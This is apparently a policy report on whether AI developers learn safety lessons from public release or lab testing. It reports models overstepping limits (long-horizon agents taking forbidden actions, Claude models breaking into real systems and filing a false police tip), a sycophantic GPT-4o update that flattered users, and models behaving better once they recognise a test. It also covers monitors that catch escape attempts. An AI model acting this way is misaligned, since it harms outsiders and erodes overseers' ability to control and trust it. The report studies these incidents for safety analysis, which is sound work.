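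That is too harsh if OpenAI is serious about the monitoring condition, because a company could fail to meet it. But a limit needs a number before anyone can tell whether a company has exceeded it. Also, perplexity measures ability, so it can show when a safeguard is due but not whether it works. And a smooth score could hide a jump like the one in the 20-step attack.

Under the proposal, frontier developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before moving on, instead of relying on use to reveal what is missing. But the proposal doesn't announce the change of plan that OpenAI had foreseen in 2023. Altman still described OpenAI's strategy as iterative deployment at the DealBook Summit on 18 November, twelve days before the proposal.

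### Competition and Anthropic's delay

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. In 2023 OpenAI had already listed an unsafe race among the downsides of deployment, and a release can speed up such a race even if the model itself does no harm. Mowshowitz notes that rivals can copy a model by studying its output, and that when one company makes a habit of releasing models the moment they are ready, others pick it up. Each of these effects leaves less time to learn from one model before the next is released.

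Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, relies less on lessons from public use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wants the industry to slow down, but considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

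Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to adopt responsible practices and make rivals want to copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that leading the field strengthens this effect but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals also copy the race to superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

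Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

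Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for them. So before the public had used those models, Anthropic had found at least one reason to wait. It may have learned that the filters were inadequate from laboratory tests, from earlier models in public use, or from both. Learning it from earlier models would be a good example of learning by deployment, since a lesson from one model would have delayed the release of a more dangerous one.

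A comment below StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic takes part in a fast race, and only 60% when it leaves the race to others, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. This is the rival argument again, and it doesn't depend on learning from use. Any company that thinks it is more careful than the rest can also make it. If two companies each think they are more careful than the other, at least one is wrong, but both keep going.

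Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have had other work for its computers anyway. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of that time isn't lost.

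Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which Lifland expects to matter more. If developers kept up this wait while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement.

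Two or three days gives society very little extra time to prepare. But the pause presumably delays the benefits of the next models by only about that long, while giving Anthropic's staff six weeks to work on security and alignment before training starts. Anyone who opposes such a pause because better AI would save lives should therefore count the lives saved in two or three days, not six weeks.

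## What releases of AI models have cost and taught

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in June 2020. Before then, it had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which people use misleading text to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had since stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

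This is fairly good evidence for premise 2. OpenAI had foreseen some of the misuse but not how common it would be, and a laboratory can't easily measure that, because it depends on who signs up and what they want. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke OpenAI's rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts might be the greater danger.

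These lessons seem to have caused little harm. OpenAI started with a private trial and kept a waiting list until it was more confident of catching misuse, and spam is a fairly minor harm. Some of the other lessons didn't require a public release. OpenAI concedes that it could have filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data more aggressively, and didn't because it thought of the model as an internal research project. Its researchers also developed InstructGPT, a version trained to do what users intend, as part of their work on long-term alignment, and only afterwards found that customers overwhelmingly preferred it.

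It is harder to say whether misuse fell, because the hundreds of offenders OpenAI caught could be most of the total or a small part of it. The company asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing, and said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the main models in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,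 which took about a day.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to a copy of OpenAI's first statement hosted on Longterm Wiki. OpenAI didn't estimate how many people the update hurt. If it led one user in a million to do something seriously harmful, up to 500 people would have done so in less than a week.

The fault came from an attempt to improve the model. OpenAI's reinforcement learning scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

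OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No obstacle to release | They looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Ratings and usage can't distinguish good advice from flattery |
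| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

OpenAI could have found the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update before releasing it to the public. The company's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its testers had noticed a problem. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught it, and OpenAI decided to add one after withdrawing the update.

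The trial is a bigger problem for the argument from learning, because it was itself a small deployment and its results were misleading. A trial ten times as large, with the same measurements, would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update. This is a mild case of Wentworth's worry about human feedback, since OpenAI trained the model partly on what users rated highly and then took their approval as a sign that the training had worked.

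Afterwards OpenAI said that bad behaviour such as deception could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned an optional early phase for users willing to give detailed feedback, and promised to announce even small updates. It also said it had recognised how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year before. OpenAI could learn that only from real use, but it could have done so from the service it was already running.

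The withdrawal worked well. OpenAI replaced the faulty model for hundreds of millions of people within about four days of its full release, whereas Waymo's cars repeated their closed-lane error five months after a recall. The withdrawal doesn't show whether later models flatter people less, and OpenAI's account includes no measurements of sycophancy from before the update, during it, or after OpenAI restored the old version.

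### Chatbots and people in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal intent. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that an updated model fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often than before.

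The first figure measures distress, not harm done by ChatGPT. Most of these people would presumably have been in distress anyway, and a chatbot that encourages them to get help may do them good. The second figure is closer to the evidence premise 3 requires, because it compares the same kind of conversation before and after a repair. But OpenAI set the standards itself and tested only the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

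Several governments and many private plaintiffs don't think the repairs have been enough. In early 2026 Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June, the same month OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). British Columbia followed in September. By then OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits, some from families, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes.

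On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona further alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The courts have not ruled on these allegations.

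The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want limits on the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models share human values. The complaints also cover "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

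OpenAI answers that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls. The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

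Those averages are reassuring about typical teenagers, but they can hide unusual ones like those in the lawsuits. The average could be 15 minutes even if one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day on ChatGPT, as long as the others averaged about 12 minutes. The states describe individual cases and a design they consider dangerous, but that evidence doesn't measure how often the harm occurs or whether it has become rarer. The number of lawsuits doesn't measure this either, because it also grows with the number of users and with publicity.

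These cases could still support premise 2, because harm that builds up over months of conversation is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. But medical researchers have given children and people in crisis extra protection for decades, so nobody needed a public release to learn that they require it. The Florida Attorney General's Office goes further in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, which alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and knowingly released a dangerous product. If Florida can prove that, OpenAI already knew some of the lessons before the harm occurred. The trials may settle this, because courts can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish.

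### A model used only by OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's best-documented case of finding a problem and acting on it came from internal use rather than a public release. In the spring of 2026, the company had a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring, it sometimes took actions during long tasks that its instructions or the limits of its environment ruled out. At least one of these actions affected people outside the company.

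OpenAI's existing tests had missed this, partly because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

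Rerunning old failures mostly shows that a repair works on the faults that prompted it, though it is a sensible first check. The weeks without serious incidents could be better evidence, depending on how often such incidents occurred before the repair. If a period that long typically had three, an unrepaired model would have only a 5% chance of having none. If it typically had one, the chance would be 37%. OpenAI did not publish the number of incidents or the amount of use.

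The episode supports the weaker form of premise 2, that a fixed set of tests will miss things. OpenAI presents it as support for iterative deployment, but employees under close monitoring found the problem, which this report calls lab learning. If a few staff could expose faults like these, the episode is a better argument for a long period of internal use before release than for the release.

In September, the month it paused training after an agent's escape, OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models. The reports may involve different models and faults from those it dealt with in July, so they don't show that the earlier repair failed.

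### Tests that harmed outsiders

Anthropic's tests have also affected people who had nothing to do with them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

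On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website's records marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later.

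Anthropic regards the four break-ins at other organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations as more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude models they were attacking a simulated network without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident affected 15 real systems within about an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in the first three cases had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

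The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

| What the investigators examined | Incidents found | Rate |
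|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 records of cyber tests that might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| About 481 million records of tests, training and other work | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| The institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

A company could honestly use any of these rates to describe how its models have behaved. The lowest includes a huge number of records in which the model had no reason to attack anything and perhaps no means to do so. The highest comes from tests that asked the model to attack a network, with the usual safeguards off. There were only 43 runs, so the true rate for such tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

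This harm would have happened even if Anthropic had never released the models, so it isn't deployment harm, but a fair comparison has to subtract it from the benefit of waiting. It needn't be large in future, since testers can avoid most of it by keeping the models off the internet. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has suspended live access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person.

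Anthropic was slow to find some of the incidents even though it had complete records. The fourth happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting records to share with METR. If a developer can overlook a break-in during its own test for seven months, it will probably overlook less obvious harm among millions of customers for longer.

It is unclear whether the models themselves now behave better. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK institute replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But they also said more often that they were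 being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test.

### Selected users first

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. In April 2026 it offered the model only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

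The danger that prompted the restriction was found before release, as one would expect of an ability that testers can look for. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model had become better at finding them in practice.

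The two months probably helped mainly by giving defenders time, which they could use whether or not Anthropic learned anything from them. The programme counts as learning by deployment only if the organisations' reports also contributed to Fable 5's safeguards. The organisations may well have shown Anthropic which requests defenders need to make, so that the safeguards didn't block too much. They could tell it much less about how criminals would try to get round the safeguards, because a company chooses its first users for being trustworthy.

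The restriction also made smaller firms and volunteer developers outside the programme wait for a tool that might have helped them. How much they lost is hard to estimate, but two months of waiting seems a small sacrifice if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic believed. Anthropic made a similar judgement when it paused general releases in November.

### What nobody has measured

Anyone can compare Waymo's injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The closest equivalents for AI models mostly measure behaviour in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published results, covers programming tests in which evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't show how many users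 lost files to either model.

According to the same summary, Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, a service that produces a billion responses could still have up to 100,000 such cases. How much harm they do depends on what the model was working on, which the percentage doesn't measure.

Independent data is even scarcer. The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, and its entry on Anthropic's tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is a summary written by AI. It mentions three organisations, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the fourth incident. The organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins, so the OECD would have had nothing to record if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. A list like this can therefore make a company that searches hard for incidents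 and publishes them look worse than one that does neither.

Companies could measure much more than they publish. OpenAI already tests updates on a small number of users and compares those users with everyone else. It could test whether a repair reduces harm in the same way, by giving the repaired version to a random group first. Suppose a certain harm affects one user in 100,000 each month and the repair halves it. With ten million people in each group, about 50 would be harmed in the group with the repair and 100 in the other, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. With a million in each group, the numbers would be about 5 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company would also have to recognise the harm when it occurred, and the trial of the flattering update shows that a company can fail badly at this when ratings are its only measure.

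No such experiment could compare releasing frontier models with waiting, because none of these cases includes a developer that kept a model in the laboratory for several years while others released theirs. Even if one did, the comparison would be unfair to the developers whose releases did harm that helped make the waiting developer's model safer. OpenAI published its accounts of the flattering update and the long-running model partly so that others could learn from them, and a developer that waited could add the same tests without having exposed anyone to the faults.
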